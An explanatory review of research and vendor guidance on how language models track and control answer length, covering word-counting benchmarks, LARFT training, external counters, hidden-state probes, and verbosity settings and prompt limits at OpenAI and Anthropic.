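A language model has no built-in word counter, and because it writes in tokens, even an exact token count would not give the number of words. To stop at 200 words, the model has to estimate its progress from the text it has written.

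### Asking a model for its word count

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could count their own words, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words. The counts that models gave for their answers were consistently closer to the requested length than the true counts were, so the models seem to have relied on the number in the prompt. The models with the most accurate counts included o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the best at meeting exact targets. This fits the explanation that models miss length targets because they count poorly, but a more capable model might do both things better without one causing the other.

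The word counts that models state are also an imperfect test of counting. The prompt already contains a plausible number, and a model may repeat it even if it could have made a better estimate.

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested counting separately from writing. Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote summaries of US government reports with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. The researchers then gave each model its own finished summary and asked how long it was. The average error grew with the length of the summary, whether the models counted tokens, words or sentences.

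They regard this as a fundamental limitation in tracking length. But the error is an absolute number, so it would grow with the length of the text even if the models were always wrong by the same percentage. A 15% error is 15 tokens on a 100-token text and 60 on a 400-token text.

A comparison within one model is more informative, because differences in general capability cannot explain the result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct estimated word counts much better than token counts, and it came closer to word targets when writing. On the government reports, it missed by an average of 33 words but 109 tokens. Familiarity might explain the difference, since people rarely ask for an answer of a certain number of tokens.

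#### A marker every 100 words

Zhang and colleagues also asked models to insert a marker after every 100 words in responses with target lengths of 512 words or more. At the shorter targets, most models placed markers close to 100 words apart. At longer targets, some models spaced them less regularly, and the gaps in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers ranged from 50 to 800 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning kept precise intervals at every target.

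The results exclude models that produced fewer than 20 answers with a marker, so they probably overstate the group's ability. Still, most of the remaining models could track a stretch of 100 words fairly well, and a typical AlpacaEval-LI limit is only 100 to 300 words.

### What reasoning adds

Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to expand a short story to 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words, and traced how it counted and revised its drafts in its hidden reasoning.

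For the 16-word version, the model numbered the words of several drafts one by one. It once counted a full stop as the sixteenth item, identified the mistake and tried again. After 466 words of reasoning, it produced a sentence of exactly 16 words.

Numbering every word is impractical for a long text, so for a target of 1,024 words the model wrote an estimate after each sentence. It estimated the nine-word sentence "It looked like the perfect day for the beach" at ten words. It eventually reported a total of exactly 1,024, but its answer had 1,088 words. For a target of 8,192 words, it planned nine sections with a word budget for each, drafted the story and estimated its length at about 8,200 words. The published lengths of the draft's parts add up to about 8,600, and the final answer had 8,961.

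The researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps mainly with short targets does not fit their own benchmark scores.

| Exact target | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 words | 58.5 | 58.0 | −0.5 |
| 128 words | 74.3 | 77.4 | +3.1 |
| 1,024 words | 53.6 | 58.1 | +4.5 |
| 2,048 words | 43.7 | 53.3 | +9.6 |
| 4,096 words | 34.4 | 46.7 | +12.3 |
| 8,192 words | 25.9 | 36.1 | +10.2 |

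Reasoning didn't improve scores at 16 words and helped most at 2,048 words and above, although scores there remained low. The main problem at those lengths is that models stop far too soon, so planning the length of each section may help more than counting words carefully.

Reasoning did not help every model meet exact targets. Across LIFEBench's six pairs of models with and without reasoning, the change in average score on these targets ranged from a gain of 5.9 points for Claude to a loss of 6.6 for DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3. On maximums, the reasoning version did worse in every pair. This suggests that miscounting is not the main reason models break limits, since reasoning gave them a chance to count before answering.

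### Training a model to count: LARFT

If poor counting is the obstacle, training a model to count should help it meet length targets. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, March 2026), a preprint with the same first author as LIFEBench, tested this on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method, Length-Aware Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, combines reinforcement learning on answer length with practice in counting the words of those same answers.

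#### The length reward

The training set has 8,732 prompts in English and Chinese, each with an exact target between 10 and 4,000 words. For a target of c words and an answer of L words, the reward is

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

Singhal and colleagues used the same formula to imitate a reward model, except that here the reward cannot fall below zero. The prompt also sets the target length here, instead of one target being fixed for a whole collection, so the reward for a given answer depends on the instruction.

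The model writes four answers to each prompt, and this version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the answers to a 200-word request have 120, 160, 210 and 300 words, their rewards are 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5. Their advantages are about −0.6, 0.5, 1.4 and −1.2, so training makes the 160-word and 210-word answers more likely.

The advantages depend only on how the four answers compare with each other, so training still reinforces the least bad answer when all four are far too long. The reward also ignores content, although the researchers discard answers that repeat themselves excessively.

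#### The counting task and the joint loss

Every answer from this process also becomes a counting exercise. The researchers put the text into a new prompt, ask the model how many words it contains, and train it to give the number that a program found. An answer that missed its target badly is as useful here as one that hit it, because its true length is known either way. The counting loss is the average of

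−log π(correct count | answer and request to count)

The full loss adds this to the reinforcement learning loss:

total loss = GRPO loss + λ × counting loss

The weight λ starts at 0.01 and falls to zero along a cosine curve:

λ = 0.005 × (1 + cos(π × t / T))

where t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. Halfway through, λ is 0.005. The model therefore practises counting most in the early stages, and by the end it trains almost entirely on the length reward.

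#### Results

The table compares this method with the original models, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on the length reward alone. Lenctrl-Bench is a test with length targets mostly under 500 words.

| Model and training | LIFEBench score | Average error, LIFEBench | Average error in words, Lenctrl-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 53.84 | 31% | 24.0 | 80.58 |
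| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 30.05 | 60% | 47.8 | 77.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length reward only | 70.94 | 17% | 9.0 | 79.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LARFT | 80.57 | 11% | 7.0 | 81.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.93 | 41% | 12.7 | 85.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 42.64 | 45% | 54.4 | 76.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, length reward only | 67.39 | 20% | 6.6 | 73.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LARFT | 77.52 | 13% | 7.0 | 81.35 |

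These LIFEBench scores are not comparable with the original benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues left out targets above 4,000 words, where models do worst. Nearly all their scores also equal 100 × exp(−2 × average error), which means they lack the original's heavier penalty for answers that are too short. The average errors are easier to interpret. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length reward cut the error from 31% to 17%, and the counting task cut it further to 11%.

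Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding the right length, without explicit practice in counting. Either the original models already had enough information about their own length to do much better than they did, or they acquired it quickly once training began to reward accuracy. Their first results understated what they could learn to do, so a model that misses an exact target may still be able to hit one.

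Rewarding length alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score from 85.85 to 73.38, while LARFT lowered it only to 81.35. The large drop occurred in only this model; the others lost little, and Qwen2.5-3B gained a point. The researchers report that LARFT lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and science by at most 2.02 points, but their table shows Llama-3.1-8B falling from 82.49 to 74.52 on the GSM8K maths problems.

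#### Counting practice on its own

Zhang and colleagues also trained the models on the counting task alone. This barely changed how well the models followed length instructions. On LIFEBench, Qwen2.5-3B's score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's went from 40.9 to 40.7.

When the researchers then added reinforcement learning with the length reward, the models that had practiced counting scored an average of 3.93 points higher than those that had not. LARFT, which does both kinds of training at once, scored another 2.95 points higher. Learning to count a finished text does not lead a model to stop at the right place, which the researchers call a gap between cognition and action, but it does make the length reward more effective.

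This is the best evidence that counting ability limits accuracy on exact targets, but other explanations are possible. The published scores measure whether answers have the requested length, not how accurately the trained models count. The counting task also kept the models' answers more varied during reinforcement learning, and the researchers credit that variety with preventing training from settling too early on a mediocre solution. An unrelated task might have had the same effect, but they did not test one. The results also depended heavily on the schedule. When λ stayed constant instead of falling, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.44, only 2.5 points more than with the length reward alone.

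#### Why supervised training made short targets worse

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised Llama-3.1-8B's average error on short targets from 12.7 words to 54.4, but it also raised the model's score on a benchmark of long answers from 64.75 to 80.87. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long answers dominate the loss because they contain more tokens, and that a model trained only on correct examples never learns where an answer becomes too long. The second explanation also fits the LIFT experiments, in which Llama-2-70B-Chat violated length limits more often after supervised training on answers that obeyed them.

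They got similar results from PositionID, a method that includes explicit word counts in the training texts. Their retrained version lowered Qwen2.5-7B's LIFEBench score from 53.84 to 31.56 and raised its average error on short targets from 24 words to 53.

Supervised training sometimes works, however. Xiao and colleagues had models answer general questions with random length targets, then changed each target to within a few words of the answer's real length and trained the models on the corrected pairs. On new questions, Qwen3-8B's average error fell from 46 words to 28, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 40 to 29. These models learned from their own answers and had a narrower range of targets than the supervised models in the LARFT experiments, which imitated answers by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The gain did not extend to sentence counts. Qwen3-8B wrote exactly the requested number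 of sentences in 49% of cases before this training and 19% afterwards.

### Looking for length inside the model

A model might have information about length that doesn't show in the counts it gives. Zhang and colleagues looked for this information in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token.

They collected answers to 100 LIFEBench prompts with targets from 128 to 512 words. For each layer, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe:

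predicted length = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They fitted the probe on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every answer. The result is the correlation between the predicted and actual lengths.

The researchers probed the hidden states at two positions:

- At the first token of the answer, the model has read the prompt but written almost nothing. Early layers contained hardly any linear information about the final length, and the correlation rose sharply around layer 10. The researchers interpret this as a plan for the answer's length.
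- At the last token, the answer is complete. The correlation was high from layer 2 onwards, which they interpret as a running count.

At both positions, the correlation was highest overall for the LARFT model.

#### Why a decodable length may not be a used one

A probe shows that the length can be calculated from a hidden state, but not that the model uses this information to determine when to stop.

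The probe in the first-token result may simply be recovering the target length, which is stated in the prompt. LIFEBench has only three targets in the range that the researchers used: 128, 256 and 512 words. A probe that recovered only that number would predict the final length well for any model that roughly follows the instruction, and better still for the LARFT model, whose answers are closer to their targets. The LARFT model's higher correlation could therefore be a result of following length instructions more closely, rather than the cause. A stricter test would give every prompt the same target and check whether the probe can predict which answers will run long.

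At the last token, the probe may be picking up the token's position in the text. A transformer needs information about position to process word order, and the number of tokens closely tracks the number of words. This would explain why the signal appears so early in the network. The signal also appears in the original model, which missed its targets by 31% on average, so having the information was evidently not enough to meet them.

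To test whether the model uses a length signal, researchers would have to change the signal, which the probing experiment did not do. They could shift the hidden states along the direction w while the model writes, so that the signal indicates a longer text than the model has written. If the model then stopped sooner, this would show that the signal affects when it stops.

In a smaller analysis for LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues varied only the requested number of words and recorded the probability of the special token that ends an answer. As the target rose to 2,048 words, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Mistral-7B assigned that token a lower probability and wrote longer answers. Beyond that, the pattern often reversed. The requested length thus affects when these models stop, at least at ordinary lengths, whether or not they keep a running count.

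### Supplying the count from outside

Xiao and colleagues use a program to count for the model. Whenever the model finishes a sentence, the program pauses it, counts what it has written so far and inserts the total into the text. The model then continues writing with the count in its context. The prompt explains what these numbers mean, and the model's weights do not change.

They tested this on summaries of government reports, short biographies and answers to general questions, with exact targets from 100 to 400 words. DeepSeek-V3 scored quality, and its scores can be compared only within a task. The arrows in the table run from the result with the ordinary prompt to the result with the counter prompt.

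| Task and model | Average error in words | Answers within 10 words of the target | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen3-4B | 71 → 32 | 8% → 39% | 4.95 → 4.84 |
| Summaries, Qwen3-8B | 61 → 21 | 6% → 48% | 4.95 → 4.93 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33 → 16 | 14% → 43% | 4.81 → 4.72 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 55 → 9 | 9% → 74% | 3.12 → 3.14 |
| Biographies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 → 22 | 10% → 45% | 3.22 → 3.32 |
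| Questions, Qwen3-8B | 46 → 21 | 15% → 56% | 8.06 → 7.50 |
| Questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40 → 16 | 10% → 44% | 7.45 → 7.33 |

In every row, the average error fell by half or more. The remaining errors are partly unavoidable, because the count appears only at the end of a sentence. If sentences have about 20 words, even a model that always stops at the sentence end nearest to its target can miss by up to ten words. Targets given in sentences don't have this problem, and Qwen3-8B met them exactly in 98% of biographies, up from 26%.

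The counter did not help everywhere, although Xiao and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. With targets in tokens, the average error rose from 58 to 61 for Qwen3-4B's summaries and from 80 to 93 for its biographies. In both cases more answers landed within ten tokens of the target, so the others must have missed by more than before. On general questions with token targets, Qwen3-8B's quality score fell from 7.83 to 6.78. Adding one worked example to the prompt brought it back to 7.83 and cut the average error to 10 tokens.

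Where the program inserts the count also matters. The researchers compared their method, which puts counts at sentence ends, with their own reconstruction of MarkerGen, an earlier method that puts counts inside sentences and writes in several stages. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries, the reconstruction brought 55% of answers within ten words of the target, compared with 43% for the researchers' method, but its quality score was 3.54, compared with 4.72.

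#### What the counter says about a preference for length

The counter adds information without changing the model's weights, so any length preference from training remains. If a model missed its target because it strongly preferred long answers, it should keep writing even after the counter reached 250 words out of 250. These models usually stopped near the target, so a preference for length was not their main obstacle to meeting an exact target.

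One reason to be cautious is that the inserted numbers also remind the model of the instruction after every sentence, and a reminder alone might make it follow the instruction more closely. Xiao and colleagues did not test false counts, which would separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the count itself. If the program overstated every count by half and the answers became a third shorter, the models would have to be using the numbers.

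Second, the result applies only to the models tested. All three have at most 8 billion parameters, and none is known for breaking length limits because of a strong preference for long answers. A version of Llama trained with a strong reward for long answers might well ignore the counter.

#### An outline instead of a count

For very long answers, structure can matter more than counting. Zhang and colleagues wrote outlines resembling a book's table of contents and had four models work from them on creative writing tasks with a target of 8,192 words. GPT-4o mini's LIFEBench score rose from 1.7 to 71.9, and DeepSeek-V3's from 6.1 to 76.4. The lower scores are averages over all types of task and the higher ones cover only creative writing, but the gains are too large for that difference to explain. The models could produce the length without a program counting words for them once they had enough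 planned material to fill it. *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) also uses structure to guide length without retraining the model.

Models seem to fall short of long length targets even before preference tuning. LIFEBench gave four base models some examples and asked for 8,192 words. Their answers averaged between 567 and 1,090 words, and some outputs included refusals. Preference tuning cannot have caused this shortfall, and a preference for longer answers would have reduced it.

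### Limits that leave room for error

All the evidence for the counting explanation concerns exact length targets. A model that counts inaccurately can still stay under a maximum length by aiming for a shorter response.

Suppose a model misjudges its length by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20% and no tendency to write too much or too little. The average errors in the table above, before the counter, are of roughly that size. The user sets a limit of 180 words. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of breaking the limit depends mainly on where the model aims:

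| Length the model aims for | Violation rate with a 20% error | Violation rate with a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 180 words | 50% | 50% |
| 160 words | 27% | 11% |
| 140 words | 8% | 0.2% |
| 120 words | 0.6% | Almost zero |

A model that aims for the length limit itself exceeds it half the time, however well it counts. Better counting makes it exceed the limit by less, but not less often. A model that counts badly but aims for two thirds of the limit hardly ever exceeds it. GPT-4 Turbo may be aiming for the limit itself on AlpacaEval-LI.

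LIFEBench helps check this reasoning because it gives models the same tasks with the same lengths, both as exact targets and as maximums. These are the scores at 64 words (or characters in Chinese), with the average error on the exact target.

| Model | Exact target | Maximum | Average error, English | Average error, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.3 | 100 | −31% | −39% |
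| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 42.1 | 99.0 | −11% | −23% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 46.8 | 100 | −33% | −6% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.2 | 91.5 | +8% | +22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.9 | 81.8 | +2% | +39% |
| o3-mini | 87.9 | 99.7 | +1% | −6% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the least accurate on exact targets but had a perfect score on maximums. GPT-4o mini was far more accurate on exact targets but did worst on maximums. GLM-4-9B-Chat also kept almost perfectly to the maximum, although in the counting test it repeated the requested number as its word count. Here, a model's tendency to write too much or too little is a better predictor of whether it stays within the limit than the size of its errors.

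The pattern can hold even for very tight limits, although they leave less room. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 99.9 with a 16-word maximum but 31.4 with a 16-word target, because its English answers were on average 41% shorter than the target.

The training experiments are consistent with this, since LIFT sharply reduced length violations without giving models any practice in counting. Among current models, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limit even when its hidden reasoning was too short to include counting the words of a draft.

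## Deployed systems: length controls and what they cost

Companies that sell access to language models have to deal with overlong answers, whatever the cause. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT‑5* lists overly verbose outputs among the recurring problems at the hundreds of startups the company has worked with. It also lists both thinking too much and thinking too little, but gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common any of these problems is.

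### OpenAI's verbosity setting

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a verbosity setting to its API, with three levels and medium as the default. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says the setting helps steer the default length of answers. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* explains that the setting affects only the final answer, not the hidden reasoning.

The launch post shows an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" at each level. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* gives token counts for two requests to GPT-5 mini, one for a poem about a boy and his first dog and one for a program that sorts a million random numbers.

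| Verbosity | Words, answer about the sky | Tokens, poem | Tokens, sorting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 85 | 560 | 575 |
| Medium | About 95 | 849 | 943 |
| High | About 260 | 1,288 | 2,381 |

For the question about the sky, low and medium verbosity gave answers of nearly the same length, while high gave one almost three times as long. Each figure comes from a single answer, so the figures are weak evidence for OpenAI's claim that the setting "reliably scales" length. The token counts seem to include hidden reasoning, because the program written at low verbosity has only 14 lines of code, too few to account for 575 tokens.

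The high verbosity setting also added command-line options, a second sorting method and usage examples to the sorting program. A developer who picks a verbosity level is therefore choosing how much the answer covers as well as how long it is.

#### Token caps and explicit instructions

The verbosity setting influences the whole answer, unlike a token cap. OpenAI's help page uses both in a request to explain the PageRank algorithm, setting verbosity to low and capping the output at 200 tokens. The low setting makes a short explanation more likely, and the cap limits the cost if the model still writes too much. A reasoning model also generates tokens while reasoning, so it can reach a tight cap before completing the answer.

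If an explicit instruction in the prompt conflicts with the verbosity setting, the instruction takes priority. In OpenAI's example, a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every verbosity level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. By the same rule, an answer to "100 words or less" should stay within 100 words even at high verbosity. This is the intended behaviour, and the launch post doesn't report how often GPT-5 departs from it. The post reports that GPT-5 scored 99.0% on COLLIE, a test of writing under various constraints, but gives no separate score for length.

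The help page warns that verbosity does not set hard limits but doesn't explain why. The levels, like a request to be brief, don't specify a maximum length. OpenAI advises developers who want a specific length to put the number in the prompt. One of its examples is "No more than 100 tokens", followed by an instruction to say so if the answer needs more room. Words might be a better unit, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met word targets far more closely than token targets in Xiao and colleagues' tests. The follow-up instruction is useful because it gives the model an alternative to exceeding the limit or leaving out something important.

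#### Too wordy in one place, too terse in another

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release. The model's status updates and summaries were too long, but its code was sometimes too terse to read easily, with many single-letter variable names. Cursor set verbosity to low and added a line to the prompt asking for high verbosity in code. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to follow such exceptions when a prompt describes them in ordinary language.

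A uniform preference for longer text should have lengthened the code too. In this model, at least, default length depended on the kind of text, so one global setting could not correct it.

### Defaults that change from model to model

A prompt that produces the right length with one model may not do so with the next. OpenAI says low verbosity is often the better starting point for concise responses from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 is more concise by default, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* cautions that broad instructions such as "Be concise" may now make some answers too brief. It recommends telling the model what a short answer must keep, such as the conclusion, the supporting evidence and any material caveat, and what to cut first, such as introductions and repetition.

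OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed responses with lists and tables. The guide suggests describing the desired style in the prompt. It does not mention the verbosity setting, though it says that GPT-6 supports the existing API capabilities of GPT-5.6. Despite its tendency towards detail, Astra obeyed the limit in MA-Bench.

Anthropic's guides mainly recommend controlling length through the prompt. According to *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Claude Opus 4.8 matches the length of its answers to how complex it judges the task to be, so it usually gives short answers to simple lookups and much longer ones to open-ended questions. Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers by default than earlier Opus models. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that lowering the model's effort setting can reduce its thinking without reliably shortening the visible answer.

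Anthropic reports in its guide that a short instruction to be concise works with Opus 5. If the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, given before the user's first message) is long, Anthropic recommends repeating the request near the end of it. Anthropic also suggests a separate instruction for reports and other files the model writes, which tend to be long too. The guide includes no measurements, and Opus 5 usually exceeded the numerical limit in MA-Bench.

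Claude Fable 5.1 tends to write fewer progress updates for the user during long tasks. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to ask for updates explicitly and to remove any instruction to keep them brief.

### The Claude Code limits of April 2026

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude uses tool calls to read files, edit them and run commands, and it often writes text between calls. In April 2026, Anthropic added limits on the length of this text and of the final response, then removed them four days later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both changes.

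Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.7 as "quite verbose" relative to its predecessor. In the company's view, the verbosity made the model smarter on hard problems but also used more output tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the model, Anthropic tried to reduce the verbosity through training, changes to how the product presents the model's thinking, and the system prompt. It added a line to the prompt, headed "Length limits", that read "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", followed by "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail."

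Anthropic saw no decline on the evaluations it ran over several weeks of internal testing, and it released the change alongside Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse, it removed individual lines from the system prompt and measured the effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the change in place. Anthropic reverted the change in its April 20 release. It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that could reduce intelligence.

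#### How strong the evidence is

The complaints provide little evidence about length limits. Anthropic began investigating them in early March, weeks before it added the limits, and it also attributes the problems to two other changes. It lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, and on March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. It had dealt with both by April 10. The main evidence against the limits is therefore the 3% drop.

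Anthropic does not name the evaluation on which scores fell, say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points, or report how much scores vary between runs. Running more evaluations makes it more likely that some score will fall by chance, but chance is less likely to explain a drop of the same size in two models. Anthropic also writes that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might do less harm in a different system prompt.

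The account gives no violation rate either. A real 3% drop means the instruction changed Claude's behaviour, because removing a line that Claude ignored completely should have made no difference, but it does not show that Claude kept to 25 or 100 words. The limit on final responses would also be hard to score, because it lets the model decide when a task needs more detail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) leaves out this exception, which makes the limit look stricter than it was.

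InfoQ also relays a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after April 20. This can't be checked against an official text. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps but not for Claude Code.

#### Why less text might mean worse code

Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits did harm. The text between tool calls may help the model with later steps by serving as notes on what it has found and what it plans to do. A 25-word limit would force it to drop some of those notes. The March bug lends this some support, because users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices after the bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. But the bug removed hidden reasoning, and probably much more of it than the limits removed from the visible text.

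The work may also have been as good as before, but the final response left out something that the evaluation counted. A similar problem can occur in code review. Anthropic warns that if a prompt asks Opus 4.8 only for severe bugs, the model may investigate just as thoroughly but not report the minor bugs it finds. Its measured score can then fall even if it has become better at finding bugs.

The drop may also have been unrelated to brevity. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15%, which suggests that superfluous instructions of any kind can do harm. Anthropic later removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5, and reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic does not describe a test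 that replaces the length limits with an unrelated instruction of similar size. Such a test would help isolate the effect of brevity by showing whether the score still falls.

If either of the first two explanations is right, some of Opus 4.7's extra text was useful, and a judge who preferred its longer output would not have been biased. In the worked example, part of the long answer's advantage D would reflect real quality, and a training penalty that removed all of D would make the model worse. LIFT-plus lost much more quality when it reduced answers to a few words. But the Claude Code result concerns a coding agent, whose text may guide dozens of later actions. A chat model answering a single question has no later actions to guide, so the harm from a length limit depends only on what the reader misses.

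### From product behaviour back to training

Outsiders cannot trace a product's answers to one stage of training without the developer's preference data, and the system prompt and settings also affect those answers. Anthropic lists model training among its ways of reducing verbosity, but this could mean new preference pairs, a length penalty or more examples of short answers to imitate. OpenAI says just as generally that it trained GPT-5 to follow requests about verbosity. That is consistent with the explanation that models need training examples of length instructions, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would have ignored such instructions without that training.

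According to these statements, developers now adjust length deliberately, so it is also risky to treat a current model's default length as a by-product of judges who like long answers. GPT-5.6 is more concise than GPT-5.5, while Opus 5 is wordier than earlier Opus models. Preference tuning might have pushed all of them towards longer answers, with OpenAI correcting more strongly in GPT-5.6, or the preference data might have changed. The published guides are compatible with both explanations.

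Even Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.7's verbosity are hard to reconcile. The account of the Claude Code incident calls the model verbose relative to its predecessor, whereas *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes it as less verbose by default than Opus 4.6. The model's response length depends on the complexity of the task, so both could be true if it writes less than its predecessor on simple tasks and more on hard ones. Neither document includes the word counts by type of task that would settle the matter.

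Developers could answer the larger question without publishing their preference data by releasing the word counts of responses from before and after each training stage, with and without a length limit.
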